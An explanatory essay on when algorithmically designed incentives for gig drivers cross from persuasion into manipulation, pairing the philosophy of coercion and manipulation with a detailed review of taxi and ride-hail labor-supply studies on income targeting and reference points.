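# When AI-designed incentives for human behavior cross from persuasion into manipulation

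## A message to a driver, and the ideas needed to judge it

An incentive scheme is a rule that pays or rewards people for doing something, together with the way the payer presents it. Companies that manage work through phone apps now let software design part of these schemes. It can pick a bonus, set a target or choose the message a worker sees. It can learn from results which version keeps people working longer, whether or not that version gives them a good reason to. Philosophers, economists and legal scholars disagree about when such influence stops being ordinary persuasion or pay and becomes manipulation.

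In a much-discussed example, Josh Streeter, then a driver for the ride-hail company Uber in the Tampa area of Florida, tried to log off at 7:13 a.m. on New Year's Day 2016. His app showed a message headed "Make it to $330", with a note that he was $10 short of that sum in net earnings and the question "Are you sure you want to go offline?" Below were two buttons, "Go offline" and "Keep driving", and the app had already highlighted the second. Noam Scheiber described the episode in The New York Times in 2017, in an investigation of how Uber and its competitors use psychology on drivers. From here on, "log-off message" means any Uber prompt telling a driver who tries to stop that he is a few dollars short of a round sum.

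Scheiber used the word "manipulate" to describe what Uber was doing. Geoffrey Manne, who founded the International Center for Law and Economics, responded in *How Uber uses innovative management tactics to incentivize its drivers* (2017) by rewriting the article to present the same practices as appeals to drivers' self-interest. He kept the wording of the message and added one fact, that "Go offline" came first on the screen. He thought nobody could say whether the order or the highlighting changed which button drivers pressed. That seems right, since a description of a screen cannot show how it affected people. But the two writers agree on almost everything Streeter saw, so more detail about the buttons probably won't settle their disagreement.

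The message, as Scheiber quotes it, offered no bonus for reaching $330. Streeter would have earned the missing $10 from his next fares with or without the prompt.

### Reasons, payments, threats and what is left over

A dispatcher can get a driver to stay on the road in several ordinary ways. She can tell him that a concert ends in twenty minutes and that fares nearby will be high. This is persuasion, because she gives him a reason that he can check and weigh against his wish to go home. She can offer him $20 extra for three more trips, which is an incentive in the plain sense, because it changes what he gets for staying. Or she can warn him that the company will close his account if he leaves now, which is coercion.

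Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer can depend on the baseline used to judge it. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual account that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines for "worse off" and "better off": what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. These can give different answers. Suppose a platform has paid every driver $50 each Friday for a year and then announces that only drivers with 40 trips will get it. This is a threat to take $50 away when judged by what normally happens, but if the platform never owed anyone the money, it is an offer by the moral baseline. Some philosophers hold that offers can coerce too, for instance when the person making the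 offer has blocked better alternatives.

The log-off message is an easier case. If Streeter had pressed "Go offline", he would have kept his $320 and lost nothing he had or was owed, so the message was not a threat under either baseline. Uber neither coerced him nor paid him extra.

That leaves manipulation, on which there is much less agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, starts from everyday tactics such as guilt trips, nagging, charm, exaggerating the advantages of one option, and making someone doubt their own judgment. Most people would call these manipulative, and writers on the subject usually distinguish them from both rational persuasion and coercion. Theories differ on whether manipulation is a matter of bypassing reason, trickery or pressure, and a minority of philosophers doubt that any definition will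 fit all the cases. Loosely, and for now, manipulation gets someone to act by exploiting how they make decisions, where good reasons alone might not have moved them. This leaves open whether a real payment can also manipulate, for example when a genuine bonus comes with a misleading countdown.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. This avoids a problem with defining manipulation as any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion. Under that definition, anyone who thinks manipulation is always wrong must condemn every influence other than rational argument, including dressing well for a job interview and, on a strict reading, offering an ordinary bonus. Both questions matter in the driver's case. Someone could conclude that the log-off message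 manipulates him, but so mildly that it hardly matters, or that it is completely honest but still objectionable because it keeps a tired man at the wheel.

Defenders of "nudges", small design choices meant to steer people without forcing them, sometimes argue that choosing an arrangement on purpose is not manipulative if some arrangement is unavoidable. Any screen with two buttons must put one of them first, just as a surgeon must describe an operation by either its survival rate or its death rate, even though patients respond differently to the two descriptions. The same entry replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The reply seems sound. The defence is weaker still in Uber's case, because although one button had to come first, nobody had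 to highlight either of them.

### Five ideas about effort and earnings

Arguments about driver incentives lean on a handful of terms from economics and psychology.

A **reference point** is the level of income a person uses to judge whether an outcome is a gain or a loss. A driver who makes $320 sees it as a gain if he expected $250 and as a loss if he expected $400.

**Loss aversion** means giving a shortfall below the reference point more weight than an equal gain above it. In its simplest form, a driver with earnings *x* and reference point *r* values the outcome at *x* − *r* when he is above the reference point and at λ(*x* − *r*) when he is below it, where λ is greater than one. If *r* = $330 and, for illustration, λ = 2, stopping at $320 counts as −20 and stopping at $340 as +10. The $10 that brings him up to $330 is therefore worth twice as much to him as the next $10.

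**Income targeting** means working until the day's earnings reach a set amount, then stopping. Loss aversion can cause it, because each extra dollar is suddenly worth less to the driver once he reaches the target. A driver who always stops at $330 works 11 hours on a day that pays $30 an hour but 10 hours on a day that pays $33, so he works less when the pay is better.

**Labor supply elasticity** is the percentage change in hours worked when hourly earnings rise by 1%. If a 10% rise in hourly earnings leads a driver to work 10.5 hours instead of 10, his elasticity is 0.5. The strict targeter's hours equal his target divided by his hourly earnings, so a 1% rise in hourly earnings cuts his hours by about 1%, and his elasticity is about −1. Economists who want to know whether drivers have targets therefore look at how their hours respond to hourly earnings.

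The **goal gradient** is the tendency to try harder as a goal gets nearer. A driver who has made 38 of the 40 trips he needs for a bonus may make two more at midnight, though he would have gone home at that hour if he had made only 20. Loss aversion, in the simple form above, doesn't strengthen as the target gets nearer, because a dollar below the target counts double whether the driver is $10 or $200 short. A prompt shown to a driver who is 97% of the way to his target, as Streeter was, could work through either tendency, if real drivers have them.

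### What "AI-designed" covers

A programmer could generate the log-off message with a simple subtraction, without artificial intelligence. A system built to lengthen shifts could also produce a similar message in at least three ways, which leave people with different amounts of control.

In the simplest arrangement, people write several messages and software finds out which works best. Yanez, Liut and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Students' Engagement to Reminder Emails Through Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied this with emails to students. A multi-armed bandit is a procedure that tries each version on some people, then sends the version that seems to work best to more and more people. A common variant, Thompson sampling, uses each version about as often as the evidence so far makes it likely to be the best. The method gives more people the better version sooner but produces weaker evidence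 about whether the versions really differ, so the researchers considered adding back some purely random assignment. Applied to drivers, the procedure would need a few candidate prompts and an objective, meaning the quantity a system is built or trained to increase. If the objective is hours online, the procedure favors the prompt that keeps drivers online longest and records nothing about why it works.

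A learned model can also choose how each person is paid. *The Algorithmic Assignment of Incentive Schemes* (Opitz, Sliwka and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on this with about 12,000 workers on MTurk, Amazon's online task marketplace. Workers answered a survey about their personality and preferences, including their loss aversion, and then pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. One scheme promised a $1 bonus for scoring at least 2,000 points. Another offered the same bonus on the same condition but described it as money the worker would get unless the score fell short. This second wording is called a loss frame because it presents the payment as something to lose by not acting. The loss-framed bonus produced the highest average output in the first experiment. In the second, giving it to everyone raised output 23.9% above that of workers on a fixed wage, while letting an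 algorithm choose among three schemes for each worker raised it 29.3%. Most of the extra gain came from people who had already taken part in the first experiment.

The company systems in the published literature are coarser. *Practical Marketplace Optimization at Uber Using Causally-Informed Machine Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a deep-learning system that divides Uber's incentive budget among cities each week, a job staff used to do by hand in spreadsheets. The system maximizes a measure of value to the business, within spending limits. Drivers' preferences affect the calculation only through their effect on that measure.

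*A General Framework for Budgeted Threshold Incentives on Request* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software from engineers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan that plans threshold bonuses, lump sums paid only once a courier reaches a set number of orders. The software forecasts each courier's deliveries, sorts couriers into layers by recent activity and gives each layer one plan. The aim is to set the threshold just above what a courier usually does, because he would reach a lower one without extra work and ignore one far out of reach. The engineers group couriers mainly to save computing time. An exact search for one plan per courier had not finished after three hours, and in a simulation five layers kept 94.6% of the value of fully individual plans. The evidence on how couriers respond also comes from simulations. Real records from 3,000 couriers were used only to test the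 forecasts of who would reach which threshold and what that would cost.

Companies may soon have the information to target drivers more precisely. *Learning Personalized Utility Functions for Drivers in Ride-hailing Systems Using Ensemble Hypernetworks* (2025) presents a model that estimates how much the fare matters to an individual driver deciding whether to accept a trip. In one comparison of two drivers, a higher fare influenced the younger one more. Two drivers are too few to draw conclusions about age, but a company could use estimates like these to decide whose bonus to raise.

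Finally, a language model can write the scheme itself, though how much it decides varies widely. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a model worded a new explanation for each user and product, but the researchers had fixed the persuasive strategies and the facts beforehand. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) left more decisions to its model. Over a five-week trial with 233 university residents in Beijing, the model used each person's profile and past interactions to write and update messages about saving electricity and hot water.

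*Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) went furthest by having a model build whole apps. The researchers asked 300 people for a goal in walking, eating or screen time. Four-fifths of them received an app that the model generated on the spot from that goal, with features such as reminders and activity feedback, and the rest got a standard app. People whose app also drew on their interests gave the highest ratings for satisfaction and for feeling that the app was theirs. However, no generated version beat the standard app on the outcomes the researchers had registered in advance. They took every measurement at the end of a single session, so the study doesn't show whether anyone walked more.

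### Whose target it is

In that last study, each participant typed in their own goal. Meituan chooses its couriers' thresholds, but it pays couriers for reaching them, so a courier has some reason to care about the fortieth delivery. Uber paid nothing extra for reaching $330, so whether Streeter had any reason to care about that figure depends on what he already wanted.

Suppose he had set out to make $330, perhaps because the rent was due, and had lost count. Then the message corrected his mistake about his progress toward his own goal, and it looks much like the dispatcher's tip about the concert. Now suppose he had no figure in mind and was stopping because he was tired. If the headline made $330 his reference point, he would see the $320 he had made as a $10 loss, although his fares, costs and tiredness hadn't changed. Or he might have aimed for $300 and passed it, in which case the app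 replaced a target he had met with one he hadn't. He might also have cared only about his hourly rate and pressed "Go offline" without considering the message.

The screen is identical in all four cases, so its wording can't settle the argument between Scheiber and Manne. Facts about drivers can't fully settle it either, because a reminder can exploit a target that a driver set himself but that serves him badly, and a driver can adopt a suggested target and be glad of it. Still, the charge of manipulation is much easier to make if the app typically gives drivers a target they never had than if it reports on one they already had. Economists have tried to measure how many drivers have a daily target at all, and have argued over the answer for nearly thirty years, mostly using cab drivers' records.

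## Taxi records: do drivers stop when they reach an income target?

Cab drivers make a good test of income targeting because many of them, unlike most employees, set their own hours. A New York driver usually leased a cab for a twelve-hour shift, paid a fixed fee plus fuel, and kept every fare. If the afternoon went well, he could go home early.

In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) used drivers' freedom to choose their hours to test the standard neoclassical model of labor supply. In that model, a driver weighs the pay for another hour against the effort, without a daily target. One good day hardly changes his lifetime wealth, so he should work longer when fares are plentiful and less on slow days, which would make his labor supply elasticity positive.

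The data came from trip sheets, on which drivers recorded each fare by hand. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, summarizes the three samples: 70 shifts by 13 drivers in 1994, 1,044 shifts by 484 drivers in 1990, and 712 shifts by 712 drivers in 1988. Camerer and colleagues divided the fares from each shift by its length to get hourly earnings, then estimated the elasticity of shift length with respect to hourly earnings. Their simplest estimates ran from −0.62 to −0.19. After a correction for measurement error, the estimates from the two larger samples ran from about −1.3 to −0.9. A driver who always stops at the same income would have an elasticity of −1. The average for inexperienced drivers was about −1. Camerer and colleagues proposed that loss aversion led drivers to target a certain income.

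### The trouble with dividing by hours

Suppose a driver works ten hours on each of two days and earns $300 each day. If he records nine hours on one sheet and eleven on the other, a researcher sees a nine-hour day at $33 an hour and an eleven-hour day at $27. Higher hourly pay then seems to go with shorter hours, even though his actual hours and earnings were the same on both days. Economists call this division bias. Unrecorded breaks can also cause it.

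Camerer and colleagues knew about the problem, so they replaced each driver's own hourly earnings with a prediction based on what other drivers earned on the same date, because other drivers' recording errors are unrelated to his own. The elasticities then became more negative. Goette, Huffman and Fehr (2004), in *Loss Aversion and Labor Supply*, take this as a sign that recording errors did not produce the result.

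Estimates based on other drivers' earnings can also mislead, however. On the Fourth of July, for example, many drivers would rather be at home. Those who work may stop early, and they earn more per hour because fewer cabs are out. Short hours then coincide with high pay even though nobody has hit a target. Goette and colleagues also worry that good pay may draw out drivers who find long shifts especially hard. The New York researchers and the economist Yuan Chou, who found negative elasticities among Singapore cab drivers in 2002, replied that drivers keep regular schedules, so neither problem should matter much. That may be right, but the 1988 sample covered only three dates, so an estimate based on what other drivers earned each day can do little more than compare those three days.

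### The range of pay in which a target matters

Even a driver with a firm target should not show an elasticity of −1 every day. Farber makes this precise with a model in which a driver earns *W* dollars an hour, works *h* hours and has a target of *T* dollars. Each dollar below *T* is worth 1 + *a* to him and each dollar above it 1 − *a*, with *a* between zero and one. The ratio (1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*) is λ, the measure of loss aversion introduced earlier. The effort of working *h* hours lowers his utility by (θ/(1 + *v*))*h*^(1+*v*), where θ sets how much he dislikes work and *v* how fast the dislike grows. A further hour therefore lowers his utility by θ*h*^*v*, which rises as he tires.

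He carries on while another hour is worth more than it costs. Below the target an hour is worth (1 + *a*)*W*, which would have him stop at

*h* = ((1 + *a*)*W*/θ)^(1/*v*).

Above the target an hour is worth only (1 − *a*)*W*, and he would stop at

*h* = ((1 − *a*)*W*/θ)^(1/*v*).

When pay is very low, the first formula applies and he stops before reaching *T*. When pay is very high, the second applies and he goes past it. In both ranges, he works longer when pay rises, with an elasticity of 1/*v*. In the middle range, another hour is worth the effort until he reaches the target but not after. He stops exactly at *T*, so his hours are *T*/*W* and his elasticity is −1.

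The edges of the middle range are the levels of pay at which each formula would bring in exactly *T*:

*W*\* = (θ/(1 + *a*))^(1/(1+*v*)) × *T*^(*v*/(1+*v*)) at the bottom, and

*W*\*\* = (θ/(1 − *a*))^(1/(1+*v*)) × *T*^(*v*/(1+*v*)) at the top.

With *T* = $300, *a* = 1/3, *v* = 1 and θ = 3, a dollar short of the target counts twice as much as a dollar beyond it, and the middle range runs from about $26 to about $37 an hour. At $24 an hour, the driver stops after 10.7 hours with $256. At $27 he works 11.1 hours and at $33 he works 9.1, earning $300 each time. At $39 he works 8.7 hours and earns $338.

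A driver who dislikes effort just as much but has no target (*a* = 0) works 9 hours at $27 and 11 hours at $33. Over those two days he earns $606 in 20 hours, while the target earner makes $600 in 20.2 hours, or about 2% less per hour. Farber rightly stresses that targeting is an inefficient way to earn money, but a driver could easily go years without noticing a loss this small.

The example doesn't explain why the target is $300. In 2006 the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that a person's reference point is what he recently expected to get, and Farber builds this into the model. With the numbers above, a driver who has no target yet and expects $30 an hour would plan to work ten hours and earn $300, which becomes his target. If he expects $33 an hour, perhaps because it is Friday night, he plans to work eleven hours, and his target becomes $363. Higher pay therefore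 lengthens his day when he expects it, and can shorten his day only when he doesn't.

This makes income targeting more believable, since a driver who quit early every Friday night would miss his best hours. It also makes targeting harder to detect, because drivers with targets can still work longer on days they know will be good.

### The choice after each fare

Hourly earnings also vary within a shift, so a daily average is a poor guide to what a driver faced at any moment. Farber had already tried to avoid this problem in *Is tomorrow another day?* (2005) by modeling the choice a driver makes at the end of each trip, to look for another fare or go home. He used 584 trip sheets from 21 New York drivers. Hours already worked predicted stopping well. Money already earned also seemed to predict it, until he controlled for differences between drivers, the day of the week, the time of day and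 other factors. He concluded that the day's income had only a small effect.

It might be fairer to call the effect uncertain. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, apply his estimate to a driver eight and a half hours into a shift. Earnings 10% above average are associated with a 1.2% rise in the driver's chance of stopping, but the margin of error runs from a 2% fall to a 4.4% rise. That range includes both no effect and the 3% rise they later found with far more data.

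Goette and colleagues object to controlling for the time of day. In this sample, hourly pay rose through the day and peaked in the evening rush, just as many drivers went home. A driver without a target should stay for the best hour and eat later, but one with a target may well have reached it by then. The control removes this pattern from the comparison, and with it much of the evidence for targets. It is there for a good reason, though, because people have families and second jobs and may leave at six for reasons unrelated to money. Researchers can't use the trip sheets to separate the two explanations. When Farber looked individually at the five drivers with at least 40 shifts each, three were significantly more likely to stop after earning more.

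In 2008 Farber estimated the targets themselves, treating each as a hidden number that varied around a driver's usual level. The chance of stopping jumped when a driver reached his estimated target. However, the same driver's target seemed to vary so much from shift to shift that his usual level would hardly help predict when he would stop. Farber concluded that income targets were of little use for explaining labor supply, even if reaching one had some effect on when drivers stopped.

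### Hours as a second target

Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, applied Kőszegi and Rabin's idea to the same trip sheets. They assumed that a driver expects to earn on a Thursday what he has averaged on earlier Thursdays, and used that average as his target instead of estimating a hidden one. They set a target for his hours in the same way, so in their model working longer than he expected feels like a loss, just as earning less does.

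In the version of the two-target model that fits the estimates, drivers usually stop when they have reached both their income target and their hours target. Suppose a driver expects $160 and 7.8 hours, the averages in the sample. On a bad day at $18.40 an hour, he has made only about $144 after 7.8 hours, so he works 8.7 hours to reach $160. On a good day at $22.80, he reaches $160 after seven hours but stays until 7.8. With only an income target, he would have stopped after seven. A small increase in hourly pay therefore shortens bad days and doesn't change good ones, which makes the elasticity negative overall.

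To test this without relying on the full model, Crawford and Meng split the shifts by whether the driver earned more or less than average in the first hour. After a good first hour, each further hour of work raised the chance of stopping by 2.8 percentage points, and money earned had no statistically significant effect. After a bad first hour, each $100 earned raised the chance of stopping by 3.7 points, and hours worked no longer mattered. They call this reversal powerful evidence for reference points.

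The numbers support that only in part. There is decent evidence that hours matter more on good days, since their effect dropped from 2.8 points after a good first hour to 0.5 after a bad one. But there is little evidence that money matters more on bad days. The estimated effect of $100 was practically the same after a good first hour (3.5 points) as after a bad one (3.7), and the 3.5-point estimate missed the cutoff for significance only because it was less precise.

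When Crawford and Meng ignored differences between weekdays, the effect of both targets shrank. Some of the apparent instability in targets that worried Farber may therefore have come from treating a driver's quiet Tuesdays and busy Saturdays as if he expected the same from both. Their estimates still imply rather few shifts ending right at the targets.

### Five years of electronic records

By 2009 New York taxis carried devices that logged the time, place and fare of every trip. For a paper published in 2015, Farber obtained the complete records for 2009 to 2013, about 180 million trips a year. He did most of his analysis on a random sample of 8,802 drivers, who worked about five million shifts.

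Its title refers to a popular application of income targeting, the idea that taxis are hard to find in the rain because high demand lets drivers reach their targets quickly and go home. Farber found that 7.1% fewer cabs were working when it rained, but hourly earnings were no higher, so drivers can't have been reaching their targets any sooner. Cabs had passengers aboard for 4.8% more of the time, but slower traffic canceled out the gain. He suspects that some drivers just dislike driving in the rain.

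Farber then repeated the 1997 analysis. He got an elasticity of −0.10 when he used each driver's own hourly earnings and compared each driver only with himself. When he used the average earnings of other drivers on the same day, he got 0.59 (about 0.37 for day shifts and 0.63 for night shifts). Holidays, when few drivers work and pay is high, bias the estimate downward, so they don't explain why his result was well above zero.

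He also checked the days on which a target ought to matter most, when hourly pay across the city was close to what the weekday and season would predict. If loss aversion is a modest 1.5 and the ordinary elasticity is 0.5, his formulas give a target range from about 6% below expected pay to 8% above it. (The working paper prints a wider range than its formulas yield.) Three-quarters of all days fell inside that range, within about 4% of expected pay. On the half of days closest to expected pay, the elasticity was 0.38, compared with 0.58 on the rest. Farber acknowledges that the lower figure is a weak hint of targeting, but it is still far from −1.

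Farber also argues, less convincingly, that income targets would explain little about when drivers stop, because he calculates that only about an eighth of the variation in hourly pay could not be predicted from the hour, weekday, season and fare rules. But his calculation uses the average pay of all drivers in each hour. Averaging removes each driver's individual luck, such as picking up an airport fare, and that luck may well be the largest surprise in his day.

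Farber also had enough records to estimate an elasticity for each of roughly 2,500 drivers who had worked at least 750 day shifts or 750 night shifts. According to Thakral and Tô, the 2015 article reports negative elasticities for a third of the day-shift drivers and a seventh of the night-shift drivers. The working paper had put the shares at about 25% and 11%. Farber points out that some of these drivers will have a true elasticity slightly above zero and a negative estimate only by chance. Strongly negative estimates were rare. In the working paper, about 2% of day-shift drivers had estimates below −0.25, and only about one in 800 had estimates below −0.5. Drivers who shorten a good day a little are fairly common, but very few seem to go home at exactly the same sum every day.

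The difference in elasticities between the shifts is hard to reconcile with income targeting. Day drivers often have to hand the cab over in the afternoon, while night drivers can more easily choose when to stop. If drivers wanted to work to a target, night drivers should have the more negative elasticities because they have more freedom, but theirs are more positive.

### Learning and leaving

Farber followed 17,076 drivers who did not appear in the 2009 records and started later. Their elasticity was about 0.3 in the second week, counting seven shifts as a week, and rose to about 0.6 after six months and 0.7 by the third year. Drivers who quit within twelve shifts had an elasticity of 0.08, while those who lasted longer had elasticities between 0.20 and 0.23 over their first twelve shifts. People who responded less to good pay were therefore more likely to leave. Their departures don't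 explain the whole rise, because elasticity also rose among the drivers who stayed.

Inexperienced drivers also had lower elasticities in the 1997 study, but theirs were about −1, whereas those of Farber's beginners were above zero from the start.

He interprets the rise as drivers learning to optimize. That could mean giving up an income target, but it could also mean learning where to find passengers and recognizing a busy night by nine o'clock instead of midnight. Average hourly earnings rose from about $25 in a driver's first week to $32 from the third year on, partly because of a citywide fare increase in 2012. In the worked example, dropping the target raised hourly pay by 2%, so most of the gain probably had other causes.

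### Money from the last hour

Thakral and Tô used the 2013 records to test whether a driver's decision to stop depends on when in the shift he earned his money. A fixed target implies that it doesn't, because a dollar earned early in the shift brings him just as close to $300 as a dollar from the last fare. In the neoclassical model, money already earned shouldn't affect the decision at all.

Thakral and Tô first had to address a weakness in earlier studies of when drivers stop. Drivers who have earned more have usually also worked longer, so if a statistical model treats hours too crudely, the effect of tiredness can look like an effect of income. They tested the earlier models on simulated drivers who stopped after a set number of hours, regardless of income. The models could still show an effect of income, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

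Their own method compares trips that ended at nearly the same point in a shift, within ten minutes of each other. It also holds constant the driver, the calendar day, the hour and weekday, the neighborhood and the weather. At eight and a half hours, about the median length of a shift, 13.2% of drivers who finished a trip went home. Having earned an extra $26, or 10%, raised that chance by about 3% of itself, to 13.6%. The timing of the money made a large difference:

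| When the extra $26 came in | Change in the chance of stopping at 8.5 hours |
|---|---|
| Hours 1 to 3 | No clear change |
| Hour 4 | +1.0% (not statistically significant) |
| Hour 5 | +3.6% |
| Hour 6 | +4.9% |
| Hour 7 | +7.9% |
| Hour 8 | +10.2% |

For comparison, another ten minutes of work raised the chance by a little over 7%.

To explain the pattern, Thakral and Tô propose a reference point that catches up with events. The driver starts his shift with an expected total based on what he usually makes on that weekday. Every fare that is better or worse than he had reason to expect changes the total he is now heading for. His reference point moves toward the new total, but only part of the way:

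new reference point = *s* × old reference point + (1 − *s*) × total he now expects.

If *s* were 1, the target would stay fixed all day. If *s* were 0, the target would adjust fully after every surprise, so the driver would never feel ahead or behind and would act as if he had no target. The estimate is 0.84 per trip. Because a driver makes several trips an hour, the target absorbs about 40% of a surprise within one hour and about 90% within four.

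Suppose a driver expected to earn $300 and an unusually good fare puts him $30 ahead. An hour later, his reference point has risen to about $312, so $18 of the windfall still feels like a gain and makes him more likely to stop. After four hours, his reference point is about $327 and only $3 still feels like a gain, so the windfall hardly affects his decision.

The data fit this model better than one with a fixed daily target, and both fit better than a model without loss aversion. In the preferred version, a dollar below the reference point counts about 2.6 times as much as a dollar above it. When Thakral and Tô held the target fixed, the figure was about 2.0. A model with a fixed target will understate how strongly drivers react because it combines recent earnings, which matter a lot, with morning earnings, which no longer do.

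### Could something else make recent earnings matter?

Tiredness could also explain the effect, because a lucrative hour may be a hard one. But if tiredness fully explained it, the effect should grow late in the shift, when drivers are more worn out, and a similar pattern appeared from about five and a half hours to eleven. Thakral and Tô also predicted each driver's earnings from how fast nearby cabs were moving, since clear roads bring in more fares without extra effort. These estimates were noisier, but money from the most recent hours still had a strong effect.

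Good hours tended to be followed by more good hours, which gave drivers a reason to stay, so they don't seem to have gone home because they thought the best of the day was over. A shortage of cash doesn't seem to explain it either, because drivers who owned their cabs, and so had savings or could borrow, reacted to income more strongly than the rest. New drivers did not react more to recent earnings than experienced ones. This casts some doubt on the idea that drivers stop using targets as they gain experience, and is another reason to think Farber's beginners mostly learned how to find fares.

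Thakral and Tô also tried a version with an hours target, as Crawford and Meng had done, and their conclusions about income held up. But they doubt that anyone can tell an hours target from an ordinary commitment. A driver who always stops at five may feel any work past his target as a loss, or he may have to collect his daughter from school.

### Busy days and lucky hours

Farber finds that drivers work longer on good days, while Thakral and Tô find that they go home after good hours. Both can be right because they measure different kinds of good fortune. Farber's positive elasticities depend on what other drivers earned that day, so they capture days that were busy for everybody. Thakral and Tô control for the calendar day and the usual weekly pattern, and much of the remaining variation is one driver's luck. On a busy day, a driver has a reason to stay out because more passengers are waiting.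 He also has time to get used to the higher earnings, and by the eighth hour his reference point has adjusted to most of the morning's surprise. He has no time to adjust to a lucky last hour. The same driver could therefore work late on a busy Friday and go home early on a Monday after an unexpected airport trip.

This may also help explain why Farber's estimate was −0.10 when he used drivers' own earnings and 0.59 when he used other drivers' earnings. He attributes the negative estimate mainly to measurement error, which surely accounts for some of it. But drivers who go home after a lucky hour would also produce a gap in the same direction.

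Evidence from other places and jobs is just as mixed. Thakral and Tô list negative elasticities for Singapore taxi drivers, California pear packers and Hawaii swordfish crews, and positive ones for Stockholm taxi drivers and Florida lobster fishermen. Some of that disagreement may come from treating any negative elasticity as proof that workers have an income target and any positive one as proof that they don't. Equally loss-averse workers can show either result if reference points adjust faster in some jobs than in others.

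The New York records support the view that some drivers have something like a target, and that it moves during the shift. The effect is modest. If a hundred drivers finishing a trip at eight and a half hours had each earned an extra $26 in the last hour, one or two more of them would have gone home. The records can't show whether those drivers had a sum in mind. An expectation they had never put into words would produce the same pattern, and Thakral and Tô also consider explanations in which some amounts stand out more than others.

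The evidence is weakest for a target that is a fixed round number. Camerer and colleagues had suggested informally that drivers might aim for a sum such as $250, or twice the fee for the cab, but with a target like that, money earned in the morning would count as much as the last fare. Streeter's log-off message named a round sum, $330. If his own reference point worked like the one in the 2013 records, it would have been close to what he had come to expect from that night, and a good last hour would have left him feeling slightly ahead and ready to stop. A higher figure on the screen could remove that feeling at once, whereas the cab drivers' own reference points took about four hours to adjust.

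## Ride-hail data and pay experiments: what happens when earnings rise

Ride-hail apps log when drivers are available for work, so researchers don't have to reconstruct drivers' hours from handwritten sheets, as the early taxi researchers did. The companies can also raise pay for some drivers and not others, which makes it much easier to tell whether pay caused a change in hours.

In *Income Targeting and the Ridesharing Market*, Sheldon (2016) used nine months of app logs from Chicago, covering more than a thousand drivers and hundreds of thousands of trips. He counted a shift as over once a driver had been inactive for more than four hours. The average shift lasted 4 hours 18 minutes, roughly half as long as a New York cab shift, and shift lengths didn't bunch at round numbers of hours.

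Like Camerer and colleagues, Sheldon related hours to a driver's own hourly earnings, then to the average earnings of other drivers working at the same time. Comparing each driver only with himself and controlling for weekday, month and weather, Sheldon found elasticities of 0.14 and 0.22, respectively. At 0.22, shifts are five or six minutes longer when hourly pay is 10% above normal. Like Farber's positive estimates, the 0.22 figure reflects busy periods rather than one driver's luck.

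Sheldon also followed new drivers through at least 80 shifts. He looked separately at those whose elasticity was negative over their first 25 shifts, as it would be for someone with an income target:

| Shifts worked | All new drivers | Drivers with a negative elasticity at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.19 | −0.61 |
| 11 to 20 | 0.27 | −0.47 |
| 21 to 30 | 0.32 | −0.27 |
| 31 to 40 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
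| 71 and later | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Sheldon thinks the drivers in the right-hand column started with income targets and soon learned to drop them. Farber found a similar rise among new cab drivers. But Sheldon picked these drivers because their early estimates were negative, and some of those estimates were surely negative by chance. Their average would then have risen later even if nobody had learned anything. The largest jump comes at shift 31, which starts the first group of ten entirely outside the 25 shifts he used to pick them. An artifact of that selection would appear at the same point. The left-hand column doesn't have this problem, and it shows a gentler rise.

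### Adding errors on purpose

Sheldon's logs were accurate enough for him to test how much recording errors distort the estimate. When he added random errors averaging 15 minutes to each shift and repeated the analysis, the estimated elasticity fell from 0.14 to −0.04.

His formula for this bias also shows how far the argument goes. If errors in hours account for a share *n* of the variation in recorded hourly earnings, a true elasticity *e* comes out as

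*e*(1 − *n*) − *n*.

With *e* = 0.14, an *n* of about 16% is enough to produce an estimate of −0.04. The simplest estimates from the 1997 taxi study, −0.19 to −0.62, would require an *n* of 29% to 67%. Errors may well have been a larger share in the taxi data, since Sheldon expects hourly pay to vary less in taxis than under ride-hail pricing. His exercise shows that small errors can turn a positive elasticity negative, but not that errors alone produced the 1997 results.

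Other researchers can't check his work closely. The company let him use its data on condition that he didn't name it or publish standard errors, which might have revealed how many drivers it had. He could say which results were statistically significant but not how precise they were. *The Impact of Behavioral and Economic Drivers on Gig Economy Workers* (Allon, Cohen and Sinchaisri, 2023) describes his subjects as Uber drivers. It also cites a 2016 study by M. Keith Chen as showing that surge pricing, Uber's practice of raising fares when demand is high, leads drivers to work longer. But drivers may also be responding to the shorter waits between passengers that come with high demand.

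### A week without Uber's fee

Uber took a percentage of each fare instead of charging drivers a fixed, taxi-style lease. In 2016, Angrist, Caldwell and Hall let Uber drivers in Boston try something like that lease (*Uber vs. Taxi*, 2017). They randomly selected 1,600 drivers from those who had averaged 5 to 25 hours a week in July, and presented the experiment to them as a promotion called the Earnings Accelerator.

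The experiment began with a plain raise. Half of the 1,600 drivers could drive for a week without paying Uber's fee while the rest paid as usual, and the rest got the same offer the following week. Dropping the fee raised take-home pay by 25% for drivers who normally paid 20% of their fares, and by 33% for those who paid 25%. Drivers had to accept the offer, and 1,031 did. The raise increased their hours by about 35%. Their average fares per hour hardly changed, so they weren't just leaving the app on.

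The elasticity was about 1.2, whereas drivers who wanted a fixed weekly income would have cut their hours by 20% to 25%. The result is several times larger than Sheldon's, partly because he measured the length of single shifts, while the Boston drivers could add whole days. The method also matters, since Angrist and colleagues got only 0.26 for the same free weeks when they ignored the random offers and related hours to hourly earnings.

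Some of the extra hours might have replaced other work, such as driving for Uber's competitor Lyft. But drivers whose cars were too old for Lyft responded about as strongly as the rest.

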